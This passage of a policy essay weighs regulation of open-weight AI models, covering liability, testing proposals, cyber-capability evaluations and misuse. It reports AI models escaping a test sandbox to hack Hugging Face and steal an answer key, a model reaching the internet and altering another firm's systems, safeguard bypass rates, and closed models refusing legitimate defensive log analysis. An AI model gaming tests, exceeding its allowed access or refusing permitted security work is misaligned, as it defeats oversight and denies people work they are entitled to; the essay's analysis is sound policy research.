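The essay acknowledges a weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the arrival of a slightly helpful model and a disastrous one. Its author expects hacking to raise the alarm anyway. But a ban passed after the first disaster would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Civil libertarians also have reason to dislike this plan, since a law written in a panic would probably restrict far more than one written beforehand.

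### What advocates ask for

Safety advocates do not all want the same thing, and the proposals differ greatly in how much freedom they leave a developer:

- A licence to develop would make a company get permission before training a very capable model, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023.
- Mandatory testing would let companies train what they like but require tests of capable models before release.
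- A danger threshold would leave most models alone and restrict only those that could contribute to a catastrophe.
- Liability would require no permission, but would make developers pay for harm that they should have prevented.

The argument for regulating models as early as training is that OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check just before release would have come too late. But a development licence also restricts research that may never lead to a release. The other proposals can be combined, for example in a law that requires tests for models above a threshold and leaves everything else to the courts.

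The safety advocates' proposals do not include a general ban on open weights. Astral Codex Ten reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights. A few have proposed policies that open models could not comply with, but they describe this as collateral damage. Astral Codex Ten argues that advocates should admit such damage openly.

### Amodei's statement

On 27 July 2026, three days after the date on the industry's open letter, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described the company as the most prominent holdout from the campaign. Amodei responded to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business, writing that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities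 a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. He wrote that whether such a model has open weights is irrelevant, and that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

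His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones on both counts, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. But stopping American businesses from using open models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

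Amodei supports three measures. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He considers this the most direct way to stop China from overtaking the United States, and says it would also make it harder to train dangerous models that American law cannot reach.

He also wants to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese companies partly evade the chip controls and get within a few months of the best American models. He adds that a blanket ban on open weights would be the wrong remedy.

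Finally, he wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as one promising method. He says testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, which he thinks may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

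Amodei agreed with much of the open letter, including its claims that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

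Amodei's denial is fair, because he did not ask for a ban on open models as a category, and civil libertarians can share his argument against stopping American businesses from using them. But he did not say what should happen to a model that fails. If officials can stop its release, he is in effect asking that capable models require a permit, which some open models will not get.

### Testing as a condition of sale

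*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an essay in the online law and national security journal Just Security, proposes testing all models before and after release for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Chinese models, like American ones, could enter the US market only if they passed, and the government could withdraw them if later tests revealed a flaw. The essay says this would not guarantee safety but would make the risk manageable.

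A government can withdraw a closed model from the market by ordering its provider to stop selling access. For an open model, it would have to order download sites and cloud companies to remove the file, but existing copies would still work. MacCarthy wants to use those companies as control points and says that mandatory reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail.

Just Security describes several designs for the tester. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The proposed Great American AI Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, run a network of approved auditors. According to the essay, a neutral international agency might be best, because every government could accept its findings. An industry body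 would know the technology well, but it could let the leading closed laboratories judge their open competitors.

The essay cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology's preliminary analysis of Kimi K3 as evidence that the plan is practical. It also argues that China could hardly object, because models must be submitted to the Cyberspace Administration and pass strict content controls before they are offered to the Chinese public. That may be a good answer to Beijing, but the comparison will alarm civil libertarians, since China uses this power to censor what models say. An American law could limit the tests to technical dangers, but its opponents would reasonably ask what would keep a later government from adding others.

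Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. A deadline for officials and a quick hearing before a judge would make it harder to use safety tests as a pretext.

MacCarthy's best argument for testing open models as well as closed ones concerns two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. During security testing, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy says this is no reason to exempt it from the tests that version 1.1 should face. If anything, Meta needs to find such a fault earlier when it cannot recall the model.

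He is less convincing about removable safeguards. He argues that people can also bypass closed models' safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. But a closed provider can notice the attempt and cut off the customer. A better answer is to test an open model with its safeguards removed, since criminals will use that version.

### Whether a mandatory test is a ban

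In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) gives the bluntest reply to Amodei: "Mandatory safety testing is functionally a ban". Iaso, a blogger who runs a Qwen model at home to summarise messages, complains that Amodei never specified the test. Iaso assumes he wants bureaucrats to review models before release, and expects this to confine progress to big companies.

Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt is more measured. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes Amodei as opposing a ban while seeking to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. He accepts that safety testing is important and that there are legitimate reasons to require it, but warns that a legal mandate can become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. He also says that vetting technology in advance has tended to work badly, and that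 Americans have usually allowed a new technology and then dealt with its dangers.

Whether a test works as a ban depends on what it measures. If officials test an open model with its refusals in place, it may well pass, but they will learn little about the versions that criminals use. If they remove the refusals first, the model can pass only if it lacks the dangerous ability. An open model that is excellent at hacking would then fail, while an equally able closed model could pass because its provider screens customers and monitors their use. The open developer would have to make the model less capable or keep it closed, since adding safeguards would not change the result.

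Iaso is right about the most capable open models. For the others, the test may be a nuisance but need not be a ban. The number of models in each group will change over time. Astral Codex Ten says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, which would leave fewer and fewer leading models in the category that Amodei calls a public good.

The newsletter Interconnects, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, predicted before the July dispute that officials would probably ban or indefinitely delay the most capable open models. At a June meeting on the federal review programme, Reflection AI, an American start-up that planned to release open models, asked for exemptions based on the models' abilities. Such an exemption would protect a company only while its models trailed the leaders.

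Buytaert proposes a standard that would block fewer models. To stop a release, the government would need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country for a similar model. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse. Under this standard, an American laboratory could usually publish a model weaker than the Chinese ones that people can already download, because blocking it would achieve little.

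Safety advocates can object that this lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. After one company releases a dangerous model, every later release of a similar model looks harmless by comparison.

### Who would gain

David Sacks and other critics think this is a case of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them to serve their own interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports their concern that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that a ban would give a few American firms a legally protected market. Just Security accuses Anthropic of trying to eliminate its main open-source competitors indirectly, but still adopts Anthropic's testing proposal.

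Masnick thinks that Amodei's stance on distillation reveals his real motive. He argues that a test would detect a dangerous ability however the model had acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation would hurt cheaper competitors without improving safety. This is a good reply to anyone who presents distillation as a misuse problem. But Amodei mainly offered the crackdown as a way to stop China from overtaking the United States, which a safety test would not do. To answer him, Masnick would have to argue that this fear is exaggerated or that the crackdown would not help. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, objects that worrying only about AI in the wrong state's hands may be sound American policy but is not a safety argument.

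Amodei's main answer to the charge of regulatory capture is the exemption for less capable models. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure, but says AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. Because the exemption depends on capability, it would protect a university's small model but not a leading model built by a start-up, the competitor a closed laboratory would most like to hold back.

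The closed companies have also supported rules that would bind them. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a separate letter in late July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. This is some evidence that the fears are sincere, but not strong evidence against regulatory capture, because a large company can afford a test every six months far more easily than a small one can.

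If the government paid for the tests, published the criteria and let developers appeal, incumbents would have less to gain. Proposals for private auditors would be more worrying if each developer had to pay its own auditor.

### Following one attack

Holding someone accountable is harder with open models because more people are involved. Suppose a start-up publishes a model that is good at finding flaws in software and refuses to help with attacks. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to stop refusing and posts the new version on a download site under a pseudonym. A criminal gang abroad runs that version on rented servers, breaks into a hospital and locks its records. Surgeons have to postpone operations, and a patient dies.

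The start-up could have prevented the attack by testing the model with its refusals removed and then deciding not to release it. After release, it could do almost nothing. The police and the patient's family can easily find the company, but unlike a company the size of Alibaba, it may not have enough money to compensate the family.

The hobbyist made the attack easier, and could have prevented at least this version of it by not posting the file. The family may never learn who the hobbyist is, and would probably collect little if they did. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that developers could have more influence over people like the hobbyist through clearer documentation, explicit rules on acceptable use and enforceable licences. These measures might restrain a company whose business is modifying models, but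 they would do little about someone nobody can identify. The widely used MIT licence also contains no rules on use.

One host, the download site, could have labelled, restricted or removed the altered model, but it holds millions of models and did not know about the gang. The other, the cloud company that rented out the servers, could see an account, a payment and some network traffic, but not necessarily what the software was doing. Both are easy to find and may be able to pay.

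The gang is most to blame, since it chose to attack a hospital, but it is also the hardest to catch and would never pay willingly. The family is therefore likely to sue companies that had much less to do with the death.

Buytaert would make each party responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, download sites for recording where a model came from, product builders for what the model can access, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

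The comparison works well for legitimate products, since a company that connects a model to its customer database can require human approval before the model deletes anything. It works less well for the gang, which builds its own product and will not add safeguards. That leaves only the developer, the hobbyist and the hosts, and none of them controls what the gang does.

### What a closed provider can do

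If the gang had used a closed model, one company would have both developed and hosted it. That company could have refused the requests, logged them, suspended the account and given the records to the police. It could also have changed the model so that nobody could repeat the attack in the same way. The family would know whom to sue, and the company could probably pay damages.

These advantages depend on the company noticing the problem. OpenAI took around ten days to identify its own model's break-in at Hugging Face, according to Mishcon de Reya, and Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions only days or weeks later, according to Just Security. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic eventually traced the laboratories, which would have been impossible if they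 had been running downloaded weights, although police would have learned little from the names on the accounts.

According to the open letter, which Willison quotes, closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is a good reason to inspect closed laboratories more carefully, but it does not give anyone a way to suspend the user of an open model.

This kind of accountability also reduces privacy. The log that helps police identify the gang is the same kind of record a dissident fears her government will demand.

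### Who would be liable

To win a negligence case in the United States, the patient's family would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused the death. Nobel and colleagues describe several defences that help open developers. Courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses, and open-source licences disclaim liability by offering the model "as is". A developer can also argue that the attacker broke the chain of causation, or that nobody can build permanent safeguards into a model that users can modify. They say that, perversely, the kind of release that is hardest to reverse may carry the least legal risk.

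Some of these defences would be weak against the family, because a death is not a purely financial loss and the patient never agreed to the model's licence. Causation would be the main obstacle, since a hobbyist and a gang both made deliberate choices after the release. The family would have to persuade a court that the start-up should have foreseen those choices. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether it is negligent to release a leading open model that later enables a large attack.

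Nobel and colleagues also point out that a developer that publishes its safety tests gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. They suggest protecting developers that disclose these tests, while penalising the reckless release of dangerous components. Courts could also hold hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, or expect businesses to check a model's documentation before using it. Nobel and colleagues warn that broad liability could shut down small open projects that cannot afford a lawsuit, and leave the market to large companies.

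Legal scholars disagree about whether openness should be a defence. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that it should not, since people who give something away should still take care. Choi compares special treatment for open-source developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. Wu (2026) proposes in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* to exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI to encourage its development, even though this may increase misuse. That exemption might cover Ai2's Olmo models but probably not Kimi K3, since Moonshot sells access to it.

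In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern the development and release of general-purpose models while regulation remains weak. Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks negligence can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in the same article, says that leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share. She adds that a court can find fault without understanding how a model works internally, just as it can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light. This reasoning would help when a model malfunctions, but less so in the hospital case, where the model did what its user asked.

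Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, takes the opposite view of liability. He points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. But the first two examples do not help opponents of permits, because both technologies also needed government approval in advance. Regulators had to authorise the vaccines before use, and a commercial rocket launch needs a federal licence.

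### Punishing conduct instead of code

Many civil libertarians want the law to punish harmful conduct without restricting the code. Schnapper-Casteras recommended this in the dispute over Chinese models, and Howard did so in 2023. This approach leaves law-abiding users free and doesn't require officials to predict what a model will do. It works tolerably well for ordinary crimes such as fraud, because society can bear the losses from the cases the police miss.

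Stout applies the same principle to companies that provide access to models, arguing that they can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost. The government accused Moonshot of distilling Fable through fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic was in a better position to detect than any regulator. Stout therefore wants closed laboratories to secure their own systems before the government restricts anyone's weights. This is sensible advice about distillation, but no access provider can stop a gang that runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

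Punishment also works badly when the harm is larger than anyone can pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected cost to society (the probability multiplied by the damage) is $100 million. A court cannot take more than the company has, so the company's expected loss is at most $50,000. If a $1 million test would halve the risk, it would save society an expected $50 million but save the company at most $25,000. A company that cared only about money would skip the test.

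Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. The government could make such a company buy insurance, but an insurer might refuse to cover a $100 billion loss, and a start-up that could not get insurance could not publish. Insurers would then decide who can publish, much as a licensing agency would. Even with insurance, no payment can make up for a large number of deaths.

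Some attackers also can't be deterred. A person who expects to die in an attack does not fear prison, and a hostile government's hackers rarely face trial. The law already guards against some of these people by controlling dangerous materials, such as explosives, before anyone misuses them. Supporters of the conduct principle can reply that the government should control the materials needed for a biological weapon, or make hospitals repair their software, instead of restricting the model. Where such measures work, they are better for civil liberties than restricting weights. Amodei fears that some biological attacks would need only widely available materials, which would leave little to control except the model.

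An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, concludes that tort law has only a secondary role in managing the most serious AI risks. It argues that regulation would probably be preferable if society had to choose between regulation and lawsuits, but that tort law should fill the gap until regulation exists.

Releasing a model is also conduct by an identifiable company. Someone who wants to punish conduct and not code could still support holding a company liable for publishing a model that its own tests had shown to be catastrophically dangerous. Such a rule would require no permit and would leave careful developers alone. It would deter large companies with a lot to lose, but not a start-up too poor to pay damages or a foreign laboratory that American courts cannot reach.

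## How much danger open weights add, and who gains more from them

A criminal who uses an open-weight model might have committed the same crime with a closed model, a search engine or an ordinary hacking tool. The decision whether to restrict open weights should therefore depend on the harm that would not have happened without them, which researchers call marginal risk. Judges applying intermediate scrutiny would look for much the same thing.

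### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Work out how much risk exists without open models.
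3. Work out what defences exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what publishing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuses, they found too little research to estimate what open models added. They also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different steps of it. For example, someone who gets a model to explain how to make a virus has described a threat but hasn't checked whether the same explanation is available in a library.

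How much danger open weights add depends a lot on what attackers could already use. In an invented example, a developer is about to publish a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks, and criminals will use it to break in 80 times a year. The table gives three versions of what they could do without it.

| What criminals can already use | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Added by the release |
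|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| The same, plus closed models with imperfect safeguards | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| The same, plus an open model that is almost as good | 75 | 80 | 5 |

The new model is equally capable in every row, but publishing it adds between five and 60 break-ins. The harm also depends on defences. If the hospitals in the last row used the new model to repair their software and break-ins fell to 70, the release would have prevented five attacks.

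Measuring marginal risk can mislead when many developers release models one after another. If twelve companies each release a slightly better model, and each release adds five break-ins, the total rises from 20 to 80. Each company could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. A regulator who relies on marginal risk therefore has to track the total as well as the latest increase.

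### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used much of this reasoning before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed that somebody would alter the model, so its researchers first trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open models, the altered gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it wasn't a big advance. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), some other open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

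This is a much better test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because it measures the version that a determined attacker would build. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and part of its reassurance came from the comparison in the last row of the table, which treats other open models as already available. Its results also don't apply to the open models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

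### Tests of hacking ability

Government institutes have tested several of those newer models. AISI built a simulated network of about 20 company machines, called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that within the same computing budget, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The most capable American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

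The test network was easier to attack than a real one because no staff defended it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A rural clinic might well have reason to worry about that, though a large bank would not.

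Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek got less far into The Last Ones than Opus did, but a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can use a cheap model to attack many.

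A second test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scores how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested, based on these results, that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat.

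That reading was reasonable in July, but not after 29 September, when Anthropic published an analysis of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. On ExploitBench it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous for general release. Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models at home, reports these figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. In another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took over the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did.

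One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it helps that others have also tested the model. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in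 controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

These tests confirm that GLM-5.3 was a big step up from earlier open models. Its near tie with Mythos Preview needs more careful interpretation, because Anthropic was comparing GLM-5.3 with a model from April. By September, Anthropic had stronger models and was selling some of them to the public with safeguards, which also raised the baseline for what attackers could already use.

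### An experiment on Firefox

The most realistic test so far comes from Epoch AI. When browser makers fix a flaw, they often publish the corrected code some days before users receive the update. Anyone who studies the fix can work out what the flaw was and attack people who don't have the update yet. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try to build such attacks for Firefox, using only what was public on the day of each release.

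It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it produced a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours.

An ordinary criminal starting from scratch could not have repeated this for $1,000, because the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation and early trials. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed, but they don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a better model might succeed. A few days later, Moonshot published the weights of one candidate for such a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

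The experiment is good evidence about what an open model adds, which is step four of the method. Attacks of this kind used to need an expert with time to spare or special access to a leading closed model. But the researchers didn't try the same attacks with a publicly available closed model, so the experiment doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 added beyond what a patient attacker could have got elsewhere.

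### How safeguards performed

If closed models refuse to help attackers and open models don't, open release adds more risk than the gap in ability would suggest. The test results mostly support this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks on ten ExploitBench tasks without stating such a purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the joint tests either.

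Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the technique, and that none of them worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Epoch AI's researchers got no refusals during the Firefox work, even from Z.ai's own service, although they had described the task as a security exercise.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks to finish safety checks and said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported. Gabriel Wagner, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The tests suggest that these precautions achieved little. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200, so stronger safeguards would also have been temporary.

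Closed models' safeguards fail too, as the jailbreak behind June's order on Fable and Mythos showed, and the comparison has to include that.

### Misuse so far

These tests measure what models can do, but criminals may not be using the models to do it. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban on open models.

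A month without a known devastating attack using GLM-5.3 slightly weakens the case for restricting open weights, since one would probably have come to light if the model had made such attacks easy for everybody. But criminals need time to learn a tool, victims often notice a break-in months later, and an investigator who finds malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it. The developer also has no records of what people do with a downloaded model.

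The known cases therefore skew toward models that the attackers did not run themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with a few successes. Anthropic discovered this by examining its customers' activity, which nobody could have done if the group had run a model on its own machines. One of the clearest cases involving an open model also came to light partly because the attackers used a hosted copy. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, sent to government officials, that used a Qwen model to generate the commands it ran. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, and the team linked the malware to Russian hackers.

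Some harm from open weights is well documented, though it involves image generators rather than language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using openly released image models on their own computers to make sexual abuse images of children. Companies that run closed image services could at least filter such requests. Open image models have therefore already added risk beyond that of closed services, but this is little evidence about the risk from hacking or biology.

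In computer crime, open models seem to have helped mostly with routine work so far. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites CrowdStrike, a security company, on attackers using AI to write hidden programs that keep them connected to a victim's network, and Google on attackers using it to write one-off scripts during an attack. Saxe expects criminals to go further with open models, using them to find unknown flaws in secret and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision.

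Before GLM-5.2, criminals who wanted an unrestricted AI tool often bought one from other criminals, or bought stolen access to a closed model. Now they can build their own from downloaded weights, an analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Another researcher told Axios in June, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released, that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks wasn't very good, and that attackers did not yet have the skill to match their ambitions. This suggests that a shortage of competent criminals was still limiting the damage, though that limit may weaken as models need less guidance.

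### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-known case in this debate, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the attackers were closed models and the defender used an open one. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the models got out of the test environment and tried to get the answer key from Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how they uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and similar credentials, and reached the database with the answers. Bloomberg reported that this took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

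Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious events, detected the attack. The company's staff then had to work out what tens of thousands of automated actions had done. Claude Opus and Fable refused to analyse the logs, which were full of real attack commands.

So Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to anyone else. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

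Defenders of open weights have emphasized this episode, with good reason. A ban on publishing weights would have slowed the response without preventing the attack, since OpenAI had not released the models that carried it out. At least one company besides Hugging Face has also met such refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when its author's team asked them to check the team's own software for security problems.

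The benefit of openness should be tested the same way as the danger, by asking what would have happened without the open model. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would probably have finished the analysis more slowly, and a few days can matter a great deal during an attack. A company that had registered in advance for access to the closed models' restricted hacking abilities would have less need for an open one. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

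Few victims could follow that advice on their own. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and owns the expensive machines that a model of this size needs. A school or a hospital would have to hire a security firm, which could run the open model for it.

The episode also shows how little anyone can tell about the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had the attacker's full log when it published its account on 16 July, but it did not know whether the model was open or closed until OpenAI provided the answer.

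### Who gains more in computer security

Some features of computer security favour defenders over time. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and a flaw is gone once the company fixes it and users install the fix. A program also has a finite number of flaws, so a good enough model might eventually find nearly all the serious ones.

Attackers can move faster than defenders. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every machine.

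A delay before strong models become downloadable is useful because it gives defenders time to find flaws first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. Had Anthropic published the weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws immediately.

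The Firefox experiment shows a weakness in relying on a head start, however. Even when defenders find a flaw first, attackers can use the published repair to locate it before users get the update. Firefox now sends out updates every week, which is fast, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers shorten the delay before updates and keep repairs secret until they are ready to send them out. These steps would also protect people from closed models, and would not require restricting anyone's weights.

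The most recent attacks in their experiment used a separate, undisclosed flaw to get past Firefox's protections. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. An outside group therefore improved a browser with 200 million users by attacking it with an open model. They could perhaps have done the same with a closed model, if its restrictions had allowed it.

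Ament and colleagues don't claim to know whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and nobody seems to have measured it. The evidence suggests that the answer depends on who is being attacked. A major browser maker, with a large security team and automatic updates, can probably use a head start well and may benefit overall. An organisation that runs old software, such as a small hospital, gets little from the head start and is likely to be worse off.

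At their current lag behind closed models, open models therefore seem to add a moderate hacking risk, mostly for people who are slow to update their software. The tests are better evidence that this risk exists than of how large it is.

### Biology

There is less evidence in biology. When CAISI asked sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so they may have been useless. Even with accurate answers, an attacker would have to do a lot of difficult laboratory work.

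To find out whether AI helps with that work, researchers need to randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or only the internet. The internet group shows what people can already do, so comparing the two groups is the most direct test of marginal risk, the danger AI adds. In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices, who attempted harmless laboratory tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible.

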